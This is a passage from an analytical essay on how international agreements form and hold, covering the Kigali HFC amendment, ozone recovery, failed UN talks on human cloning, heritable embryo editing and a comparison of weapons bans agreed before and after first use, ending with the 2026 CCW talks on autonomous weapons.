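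Nordhaus and Boyer's cost estimate ranged from 91 billion dollars with worldwide trading of emission permits to 852 billion with no trading. Sunstein stresses that he is describing what American officials believed and does not endorse the figures. He also thinks a well-designed climate agreement would benefit the world. His article explains why this treaty failed to attract the United States.

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who replied to Sunstein in 2008, argued that the comparison plays down the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on a law blog, objects that governments do not always act on a country's total gains and losses. A policy can benefit a country overall and still fail because a well-organised industry would lose. This objection fits the European record on ozone,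 where ICI's interests seem to have counted for more than the skin cancer that Europeans might have avoided.

Two treaties are also too few to separate the effects of distribution from those of cost. Kyoto was worse for the United States on both, because fossil fuels powered most of its economy and had no substitutes as cheap or as readily available as those for CFCs.

### The Kigali amendment

A later agreement, on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), allows a closer comparison. Many users replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not harm ozone but can trap thousands of times more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them. Rich countries began cutting in 2019 and have until 2036 to reach an 85 per cent reduction. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024, and a smaller group that includes India has until 2028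 to do so. The protocol's fund pays for part of the change.

The Kigali amendment addresses the same danger as Kyoto but covers only a narrow group of gases. Developing countries accepted limits, and American companies were already selling newer refrigerants. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. According to WMO, 164 parties had ratified it by September 2025. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) puts the warming it is expected to avoid at 0.3 to 0.5 °C by 2100. The danger was no more certain to American senators than it had been with Kyoto, but the amendment cost less and, in their eyes, shared the cost more fairly.

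### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep their current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), scientists have published the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

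The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was small, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres. NOAA attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex. Its scientists estimate that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

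Recovery could still take longer than the 2022 assessment expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade. The protocol largely exempts these raw materials because manufacturers were supposed to use them up making other products. Members are also struggling to explain why measurements of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, imply much higher emissions than countries report. In November 2026 they asked their scientific panel for more analysis but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

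## Human cloning and heritable genome editing

The ozone treaty began as a limited agreement that governments later tightened. In 2001 they could have made a similar start on human cloning, because nearly all of them wanted to ban cloning to produce babies. Many insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, others refused, and in 2005 the United Nations settled for a vague, non-binding declaration.

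### Three techniques

To clone an animal, biologists replace an egg's nucleus, the part that holds most of a cell's DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. The egg can then develop into an embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a womb to grow into a baby. In therapeutic cloning, researchers take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it. Stem cells can turn into many kinds of cell, so doctors hope to use them to grow tissue that matches a patient. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, points out that neither name is scientifically accurate. People who believe that life begins at fertilisation consider therapeutic cloning reproductive too.

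Heritable genome editing alters an embryo's DNA instead of copying someone else's. Researchers inject a molecular tool such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, and try to get the cell to repair the cut with a new sequence. If the embryo develops into a person, that person's children can inherit the change. Doctors already use CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease, but that treatment edits cells that play no part in reproduction, so patients do not pass on any errors.

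### After Dolly

In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. She was the only lamb they got from 277 eggs. Many countries later banned human cloning, though Langlois notes that most of their laws name the method used for Dolly and so don't cover newer ones.

International organisations also moved quickly. In November 1997, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration against reproductive cloning. In January 1998, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding protocol for signature. The protocol bans creating a human being genetically identical to another but lets each country define "human being", so governments that disagreed about embryos could sign the same text.

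The protocol supplements a 1997 convention on medicine and is open only to countries that have signed that convention. Germany thought the convention too permissive and Britain thought it too restrictive, so neither signed. The convention also forbids deliberate changes to the genome of a person's descendants. Its drafters wrote that rule about fifteen years before biologists turned CRISPR into an editing tool, and it now binds roughly thirty European countries. The ban has lasted, but it required little of governments at the time because nobody could safely make such changes.

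| Year | Text | What it opposes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Council of Europe convention | Heritable changes to the genome | About thirty European countries |
| 1997 | UNESCO declaration | Reproductive cloning | Nobody |
| 1998 | Council of Europe protocol | Creating genetically identical people | 23 of 47 members by 2016 |
| 2000 | EU charter of rights | Reproductive cloning | EU bodies, and members when they apply EU law |
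| 2005 | UN declaration | Cloning that conflicts with human dignity and the protection of life | Nobody |

### The United Nations talks

Since so few countries were bound, France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly in 2001 to negotiate a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. The conditions looked favourable. Most cloned animals died before or soon after birth, so even most people who saw nothing wrong with cloning in principle agreed that trying it on humans would be unethical. No government had a programme to give up. According to *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning laws, all countries agreed that reproductive cloning should be illegal.

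France and Germany wanted to ban reproductive cloning first and leave therapeutic cloning for later. The United States and Spain wanted to ban both at once, and Costa Rica drafted a text that would have required every state to make all human cloning a crime. Supporters of a total ban feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would implicitly approve of therapeutic cloning. Many of them would rather have had no treaty than a partial ban, and countries that wanted therapeutic cloning research felt the same way about a total ban.

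Both camps could accept having no agreement because each government remained free to ban whatever it liked at home. A cloned baby in another country would not threaten anyone's security the way a missile would, so agreement was less urgent, even though governments would have had to give up very little to reach one.

Therapeutic cloning also became harder to give up as the talks went on. When the Council of Europe opened its protocol for signature in January 1998, nobody had yet grown stem cells from human embryos. American researchers did so that November. Britain legalised research on therapeutic cloning in 2001. In February 2004, a South Korean team led by Hwang Woo-suk announced that it had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and that August Britain licensed its first project. A total ban would have stopped work that Britain and South Korea were paying for and expected to lead.

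Investigators found within two years that Hwang had fabricated his results. Langlois dates the first successful therapeutic cloning with human cells to 2013, so the governments that defended the research in 2004 were protecting a benefit that was almost a decade away.

In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone a decision for two years, as members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference had proposed. The Assembly later cut the delay to one year. A year after the committee's vote, neither camp had enough support to impose its treaty, so the negotiators turned to a non-binding text. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) passed on 8 March 2005 with 84 votes for, 34 against and 37 abstentions.

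The declaration asks governments to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government can read this as a ban on all cloning or only on the kinds it already opposes. Germany and France had started the process together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. Britain also voted against it because the text did not explicitly allow therapeutic cloning. Britain said the declaration would not affect research already under way, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. President George W. Bush's administration claimed a victory, but the United States had no national ban on human cloning, as a supporter of the total ban complained in The New Atlantis, and no limits on privately funded embryo research.

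All sides agreed on banning reproductive cloning, but the countries that wanted a total ban had a reason to refuse a treaty limited to that. Their support for it was their only leverage for concessions on embryos, and once the treaty was signed, the other countries would have had little reason to return to the subject. The phased approach worked for ozone because members who wanted stricter limits saw the first cuts as progress, whereas opponents of therapeutic cloning saw the first phase as a step backwards.

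An earlier treaty might have avoided some of this. In 1998 governments could still leave "human being" undefined because few had laboratories that depended on the definition. But the argument about embryos is much older than stem cell research, and the United States was not defending an industry. In most of the cases so far, governments fought over who would gain or lose, while here many disagreed about whether an embryo counts as a person, which experiments cannot settle.

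### UNESCO tries again

UNESCO reopened the question in 2008, when its committee of independent experts set up a working group. The group recommended a binding convention that year, only more international dialogue in 2009, and a convention or moratorium in 2010. A second committee, of government representatives, feared a repeat of the UN talks. Germany and Brazil called a convention premature in 2010, and one expert asked why they had thought it timely in 2001.

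In 2011 the expert committee, which decided by consensus, declined to adopt the working group's statement because its members now disagreed. Langlois, who attended, reports that the public session on cloning lasted little more than an hour. The outgoing chairman thought consensus would never be possible because the dispute was about the status of the embryo. By then biologists had learned to make cells much like embryonic stem cells from ordinary skin cells. This gave countries less reason to defend therapeutic cloning, but it did not revive the treaty.

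In 2015 the experts again called for a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and this time the government representatives found the recommendations "pertinent and timely". Langlois can only speculate about why. The United States had left the committee, the meetings allowed more time for discussion, and the success of 2013 may have made a cloned baby seem a real possibility. If the last reason mattered, a more concrete danger made governments more willing, but only to endorse the idea of a ban. UNESCO did not start drafting a treaty, and *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, a 2026 review, describes the UN declaration as still not binding.

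Langlois suggests that UNESCO might achieve more by sharing model laws and asking governments for voluntary pledges. That would help countries without cloning laws, which the working group thought most needed a convention, but it would not stop a government that wanted to allow cloning.

### The edited babies of 2018

While UNESCO discussed cloning, biologists learned to edit embryos. Annas, Andrews and Isasi's *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) had proposed a single treaty against both cloning and inheritable alterations, but governments did not take up the idea. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and had broad public support.

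In November 2018, at the next summit, in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Biologists had all observed the temporary halt on recombinant DNA before the Asilomar conference, but He Jiankui ignored a consensus that nobody had written into an enforceable rule. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China then amended its criminal law to cover implanting edited or cloned embryos.

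In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a global moratorium in the journal *Nature*. Each country would promise not to allow pregnancies with heritable genome edits for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, it could allow them if it gave notice, explained its reasons and had broad support at home. The proposal left out laboratory research on embryos, and so avoided the question that had divided the UN. Even so, BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that stem cell scientists disagreed over it. Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, strongly supported it. Governments did not negotiate such a promise.

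A visible breach led to a tougher law in the country where it happened, but not to a treaty. One reason may be that many other countries already had laws against the practice. Another may be that the children seemed healthy, so the public had no disaster like Chernobyl to react to.

### Where things stand in 2025 and 2026

Embryo editing is becoming more precise. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and the cell may repair the cut badly or lose a whole chromosome. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without a full cut. Researchers at the University of Cambridge who used it on human embryos report that it carries a far lower risk of chromosome errors. American scientists have also used a more precise technique to edit embryos that they did not intend for pregnancies. The biochemist Alexis Komor said "the cat's out of the bag" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human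 embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

The remaining obstacle is checking the edited embryo. An editing tool may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, or change them in different ways, which biologists call mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so the rest may contain undetected errors. In 2020, national academies in the United States and Britain found it "difficult to envision" a solution.

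Scientific bodies want to keep delaying heritable genome editing. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers, companies and patients called for a ten-year global moratorium. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence on safety, the small number of uses and the absence of ethical agreement. The organisations' members mostly work on treatments whose genetic changes are not inherited, so a moratorium restricts little of their work and protects their field from a scandal. In November 2025, the group asked for "enforceable global governance" after reports of commercial plans. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the case for a moratorium in August.

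Several start-ups disagree. The first company to announce plans for gene-edited babies was Manhattan Project, co-founded by Cathy Tie (NPR, 2025). It closed in March 2026 after the founders fell out, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. Another company, Preventive, is studying whether editing can be safe enough to prevent serious genetic conditions. Bootstrap Bio has made intelligence a key part of its pitch.

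American law is an obstacle for them, but a weak one. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause lasts only as long as each bill, so it works like a moratorium that is reviewed every year. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports talk among the technology's supporters that Congress might drop it. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around federal prohibitions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, which is critical of her plans. Private contracts are another barrier, because the Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research centre that licenses the newer editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes.

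Companies could also go abroad. Undark cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought that month that the technique would be ready in three to five years. The three gene therapy organisations estimate that understanding the risks will take much more than a decade.

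### Did restraint hold because few people wanted the technology?

Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby in the 29 years since the Dolly announcement, and He Jiankui's experiment remains the only confirmed case of edited babies. On one view, this has little to do with law, because few people wanted either technology and neither was safe enough to sell.

Cloning fits this view well. In 2018 Chinese researchers implanted 79 cloned embryos to produce two live monkeys, a failure rate that few parents or clinics would accept. The United States provides a rough test, because it never passed a national ban and still had no cloned babies. But some states banned cloning, and the FDA announced in 1998 that anyone attempting it would need its permission, so American clinics were never entirely free to try.

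There is also little medical need for embryo editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose an unaffected embryo. Editing would help only those whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, cited by Undark, found that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States would qualify. A 2020 report by the American and British academies estimated that up to 200 couples in India were certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia. In sub-Saharan Africa, there may be thousands in the same position with sickle cell disease. Because most families already have an alternative, little is lost by holding back on embryo editing.

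Demand could grow, however. Berry argued at Berkeley that screening already deals with most disease, and that the real use of editing is enhancement, such as taller or smarter children. Geneticists doubt that editing would work for intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects the technology to spread through pressure rather than enthusiasm, because parents might reluctantly edit their children to keep up with other families.

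The companies' behaviour also suggests that law has mattered, since they would not need to lobby Congress or consider the Emirates if safety and a lack of customers were the only obstacles. Hurlbut credits the spending clause with having "held a line". He Jiankui went ahead although the technique was unsafe and there were easier ways to protect children from HIV, so neither obstacle is enough to stop a determined individual. Weak demand and obvious danger probably allowed modest national rules to work without a treaty.

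Those conditions are weakening faster for embryo editing than for cloning. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist in Rotterdam, told Undark that the best time to regulate is when a society knows enough to choose well but can still change course, and that this time may come soon for heritable editing. Rumiana Yotova, a human rights lawyer at Cambridge, wants governments to agree on minimum standards before companies offer the technology. A treaty that banned only pregnancies from edited embryos would require little of the United States, Britain and China, which already forbid them. It would become harder to negotiate if one country let clinics offer editing and foreign patients began paying for it.

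## Weapons banned before and after their first use

A treaty on edited embryos would come before any clinic offers the technique, and governments have often tried to ban weapons at the same early stage. Scharre and Lamberth, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, listed 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They judged how far each attempt restrained armies but did not record whether it came before or after the weapon was in use, which can usually be determined from the weapon's history.

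Eleven of the 44 cases don't help with timing. Seven are pre-modern. Three involve tacit restraint, on saw-backed bayonets, neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons, so they have no agreement date. One is a general ban on needless suffering that names no weapon. For the other 33, "before" means that no armed force had fielded the weapon when governments settled the text. For a rule about a place, it means that no armed force had put the weapon there by then. "Held" covers every case that Scharre and Lamberth call successful, including "largely" and "generally" successful.

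| Timing | Outcome | Rules | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Held | Weapons in Antarctica (1959), weapons of mass destruction in space (1967), weapons on the Moon (1967), nuclear weapons on the seabed (1971), fragments that X-rays cannot detect (1980), blinding lasers (1995) | 6 |
| Before | Failed | Gas shells (1899), bombing of undefended cities (1907) | 2 |
| Doubtful | Held | Nuclear-free zones (1967 to 1996), biological weapons (1972), altering the environment as a weapon (1976) | 3 |
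| Doubtful | Held partly or for a time | Exploding bullets (1868), bombs dropped from balloons (1899 and 1907) | 2 |
| Doubtful | Failed | Proposed bans on submarines (1899 and 1921-22) | 1 |
| After | Held | Expanding bullets (1899), poison (1899 and 1907), gas and germ warfare (1925), nuclear tests (1963 to 1996), spread of nuclear weapons (1968), size of nuclear arsenals (1972 to 2011), exports useful for chemical and biological weapons (1985), chemical weapons (1993), landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) | 10 |
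| After | Held partly or for a time | Size of navies (1922 to 1936), missile defences (1972), incendiary weapons (1980), missile exports (1987 and 2002), intermediate-range missiles (1987), conventional forces in Europe (1991), exports of conventional arms (1996) | 7 |
| After | Failed | Rules for submarine attacks (1907 to 1936), rules on placing landmines (1980) | 2 |

Biological weapons are the most disputed of the doubtful cases. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* counts the 1972 treaty banning them among the successful advance bans, while *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, counts it among the bans that followed use in war. The second reading is stronger, because Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War and the United States had kept an arsenal until 1969.

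The United States seeded clouds over Laos to wash out enemy supply routes before the 1976 ban on environmental warfare. Austria sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs over Venice in 1849, and Russia developed exploding bullets before it proposed banning them. Few navies had submarines in 1899, but many did by 1921. The nuclear-free zones banned a weapon that had long existed, in regions that mostly had none.

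Excluding the doubtful cases, 6 of 8 early rules held, compared with 10 of 19 late ones. But if every doubtful success counts as late and every doubtful failure as early, the figures become 6 of 11 and 13 of 22, and the early rules no longer have an advantage. With so few cases, classifying one or two differently changes the result.

The early and late rules also had different purposes. Four of the six early successes kept weapons out of places where hardly anyone wanted them, such as Antarctica and the seabed. Many of the late rules limited weapons that governments meant to keep. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the warship tonnage of Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. It prevented an expensive naval race among them for 14 years, until Japan, which had always resented its share, let it expire.

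Like most records of past agreements, the list leaves out nearly all the failed proposals, so it is much better evidence of whether early rules last than of whether they are easier to reach. Some of its verdicts have also become outdated since 2022. For example, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### Balloons and gas shells, 1899

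At the 1899 Hague conference, governments banned expanding bullets, shells that spread asphyxiating gas, and bombs dropped from balloons. Scharre and Lamberth call all three emerging technologies and note that only the ban on expanding bullets kept the weapon off the battlefield. But British troops had already fired expanding bullets in India and Sudan, so the ban that held was the only one on a weapon already in use.

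The delegates had no reason to think that a bomb from a balloon would cause more suffering than a shell from a cannon. They worried that balloons could cross the front and bomb undefended cities, but they did not know how the technology would develop, so they banned the bombs for only five years. By the time governments renewed the ban in 1907, it had lapsed, and airships and aeroplanes were flying. Among the major powers, only Britain, the United States and China ratified the renewal. This ban supports the case for early agreement better than any other weapons ban, because the powers accepted it while flight was still a novelty and most declined it once flight was practical. Temporary terms helped Intelsat to attract members, but here they let governments leave just as the weapon became useful.

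In 1907 governments also banned the bombardment of undefended towns by any means. When Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, it argued that the city had defences. It did, but air defences were then so weak that hardly any city could protect itself. The drafters' distinction between defended and undefended towns made sense for sieges but little sense for bombers.

The gas ban had a similar flaw. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan refused to support it partly because nobody had yet made a gas shell, so governments would be voting without knowing what it could do. The others banned the shells anyway. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the French lines, killing or injuring about 6,000 men. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the ban covered only gas from projectiles.

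Scharre and Lamberth think this was technically correct but a poor excuse, since Germany had already fired gas shells twice. The 3,000 it used in October 1914 had no effect, and the 18,000 it fired at Russian positions in January failed because the chemical liquefied in the cold. Britain released its own chlorine within months. Soon both sides were firing gas shells and no longer pretended to follow the 1899 rule.

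The armies of 1915 did not know how useful gas would be. Each side could imagine that gas would win the war, which made it harder to keep their promise not to use it. They were also desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and Germany feared that France, which had tried tear gas grenades, would develop something better first.

### The gas protocol of 1925

Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and soldiers with masks usually survived it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of all poison gas, however delivered, and for the first time banned germ warfare. Many governments reserved the right to use gas against an enemy who used it first.

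In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but used hardly any in battle. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that the law was decisive, since the ban in place in 1914 had not prevented the use of gas in the First World War. They argue that by 1939 both sides knew that using gas would bring retaliation and little advantage. Britain did plan to use it if Germany invaded, but against dockworkers in captured ports, because it expected ordinary explosives to work better against troops on the beaches.

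The rule was weaker where retaliation was impossible. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Italy had used it against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. In a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, cited by Lamberth and Scharre, James Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare.

The two gas bans come close to a controlled test, and the later one worked much better. By then, experience had shown that gas was horrible and that armies lost little by giving it up. But the later ban was also simpler, because it had no loophole for gas released from canisters, and large stocks on both sides made reprisal a real threat. Timing probably mattered mostly because of what the generals had learned about the weapon.

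### Blinding lasers

According to Project Ploughshares, the ban on blinding lasers is the main exception to the rule that governments ban weapons only after seeing the harm. In the early 1990s, lasers were becoming good enough to blind soldiers at a distance, and by 1995 a Chinese company was offering such a weapon for sale. That year the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons, adopted a protocol against blinding lasers.

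The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the unaided eye. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, damage an enemy's sensors or dazzle people temporarily. Blinding someone by accident during a lawful use is not a violation. The drafters set no limit on a laser's power, so better lasers do not make the rule obsolete. A ban on lasers above a certain strength would have banned useful equipment or failed to cover new designs.

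Armies therefore gave up little under the ban. A soldier who cannot blind an enemy may still dazzle or shoot him, and Scharre and Lamberth admit it is not obvious why blinding is worse than killing. They consider the ban a success because no army has fielded such weapons, though many could build them. They also suspect that if lasers with other purposes began to blind soldiers in large numbers, deliberate blinding would soon follow. Armies are now starting to field powerful lasers against drones, so the ban may face its first serious test.

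### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological arsenal in 1969, after officials concluded that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons, whereas the 1925 protocol had banned only their use. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

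The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start, and the secret programme that was taking shape at the time of Asilomar ran into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Scharre and Lamberth still call the treaty generally successful, with some exceptions. That is generous, because the main exception was one of the two most powerful members and most of the others had no programme to give up.

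Inspecting for biological weapons would have been difficult, since the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Negotiators later drafted a system of visits and declarations, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors, and by 2022 they had overseen the destruction of 99 per cent of the stocks that members had declared, but Syria used gas after joining. Washington could easily accept the lack of a verification system for biological weapons in 1972 because it thought it was giving up a weapon of little value, whatever Moscow did.

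### Landmines

The danger of landmines was already concrete by the 1990s. A 1980 CCW protocol had allowed armies to lay mines if they kept them away from civilians or marked the minefields. Many armies ignored these limits, and some mined civilian areas on purpose. By the middle of the decade, there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and they were killing thousands of civilians.

Six campaign groups launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reviewed its mine rules in 1995, only 14 countries supported a ban, and the convention's consensus rule let a single objection block one. Supporters then pursued a treaty outside the convention. In October 1996 Canada challenged governments meeting in Ottawa to return within a year to sign one, and 122 did so in 1997. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and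 countries had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines. The ban also uses a convenient definition, which covers mines that a person sets off but allows anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that kill anyone who tampers with them. Even so, it influenced countries that hadn't joined. In 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, though later administrations withdrew and then restored that promise.

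Scharre and Lamberth suspected in 2022 that many members of the Mine Ban Treaty had given up mines because, after the Cold War, they did not expect to need them. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine led Russia's neighbours to reconsider. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, and all five had left by February 2026. Ukraine, also a member, announced that it was suspending its obligations.

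Almost thirty years after governments agreed to give up mines, the weapons had become much more valuable to countries that feared a land invasion, though mines were no less dangerous to civilians. Keeping the agreement therefore meant a greater sacrifice for those countries. The stakes can change long after they first become clear, and this can weaken even an agreement reached late.

### Military value and a clear line

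Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a weapon's military value matters most, and that governments weigh it against how horrible the weapon seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet the nuclear powers keep their bombs while nearly every country has renounced gas. Scharre and Lamberth build on the work of the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who also treat a weapon's effectiveness as probably the most important factor.

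Concluding that a weapon had little value because armies gave it up risks circular reasoning. Gas does have military uses. It forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and aim. Scharre and Lamberth recognise this, and they attribute much of the gas ban's success to its simplicity. They borrow the idea of a "focal point" from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noted that two enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on "no gas", whereas "some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom.

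Limits on bombing in the Second World War were harder to keep than the ban on gas, because a bomber crew could break them by accident, while commanders could keep gas locked in depots. In 1939 Britain and Germany both said they would avoid bombing civilians, and for a time Hitler forbade attacks on British cities. But both countries allowed attacks on military targets, many of them in or near towns, and their bombers could not aim accurately. On 24 August 1940 lost German crews bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and within weeks Germany began the Blitz.

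Timing matters more for the details of a rule. Drafters who regulate a weapon before its first use have to guess how it will work, and they often guess wrong. In 1899 most delegates thought submarines would only defend coasts. The law of the sea required a warship to warn a merchant vessel and protect its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost its only protection, and it had no room for the merchant crew. German submarines generally tried to follow the law in 1914, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on approaching submarines. Germany stopped trying for good in 1917. Governments still wrote similar rules into treaties in 1930 and 1936, and navies broke them again.

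The 1868 ban on exploding bullets applied to projectiles under 400 grams. Armies now routinely break that limit with small explosive and tracer rounds, but they still mostly respect the ban's purpose and rarely use bullets meant to explode inside a person.

Once a weapon exists, drafters can be much more precise and can write exemptions that nobody could have written in advance. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Australia had insisted on terms that let it keep a shell containing two anti-tank charges.

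Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise governments to frame early bans around a weapon's intended use, as with lasers. But a weapon's purpose is harder to check than its weight. An inspector can weigh a bullet but has to infer what a laser is for from its design. This difficulty matters little if few armies want the weapon, but a great deal if it might decide a war.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Campaigners have called for a ban since 2012, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing one in 2014. They hoped to repeat the convention's ban on blinding lasers, but Israel had been selling an autonomous weapon since the 1990s, a drone that circled until it detected an enemy radar and then dived into it.

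The talks on autonomous weapons produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019 but no treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel already opposed negotiating binding rules in 2018, when such weapons were rare. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that drones in Libya might have hunted retreating fighters without a link to an operator.

The war in Ukraine then gave both armies a strong reason to want more autonomous weapons. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers add software that can finish the attack without the pilot. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that armed forces have also used AI-assisted weapons in Sudan and the Middle East.

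The CCW's review conference in Geneva was due to end on 20 November 2026 but ran into the following morning. Nearly 100 of the 128 member states wanted to negotiate binding rules. At first a majority backed a plan to finish a protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted it within a year. The rest of the week's bargaining was largely behind closed doors. The fullest account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral.

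By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a new text proposed a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone present could explain the term, because the CCW is already a framework. At about two in the morning the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three both were out of the draft. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

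Drafting will take place over the next two years, according to the Swiss chairman quoted in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) calls the deal watered down because it leaves open whether the result will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The drafting will also proceed by consensus, so either country can block a treaty again.

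Delay alone does not explain the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons. The main producers refused binding rules years before the fighting in Ukraine, probably because they already expected to be good at making these weapons. Use in war has certainly given them more to lose from a ban. It has also made the danger clearer, and the UN secretary-general, the Pope and the Red Cross have all called for binding rules, but the United States and Russia have not changed their positions.

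Autonomous weapons are also hard to distinguish from other weapons. Two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, which an army can change after an inspector leaves. Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning weapons by features that outsiders can see. For example, governments worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. That ban would be easier to verify, but governments would have to give up many more weapons, including drones that Russia and Ukraine now depend on every day.

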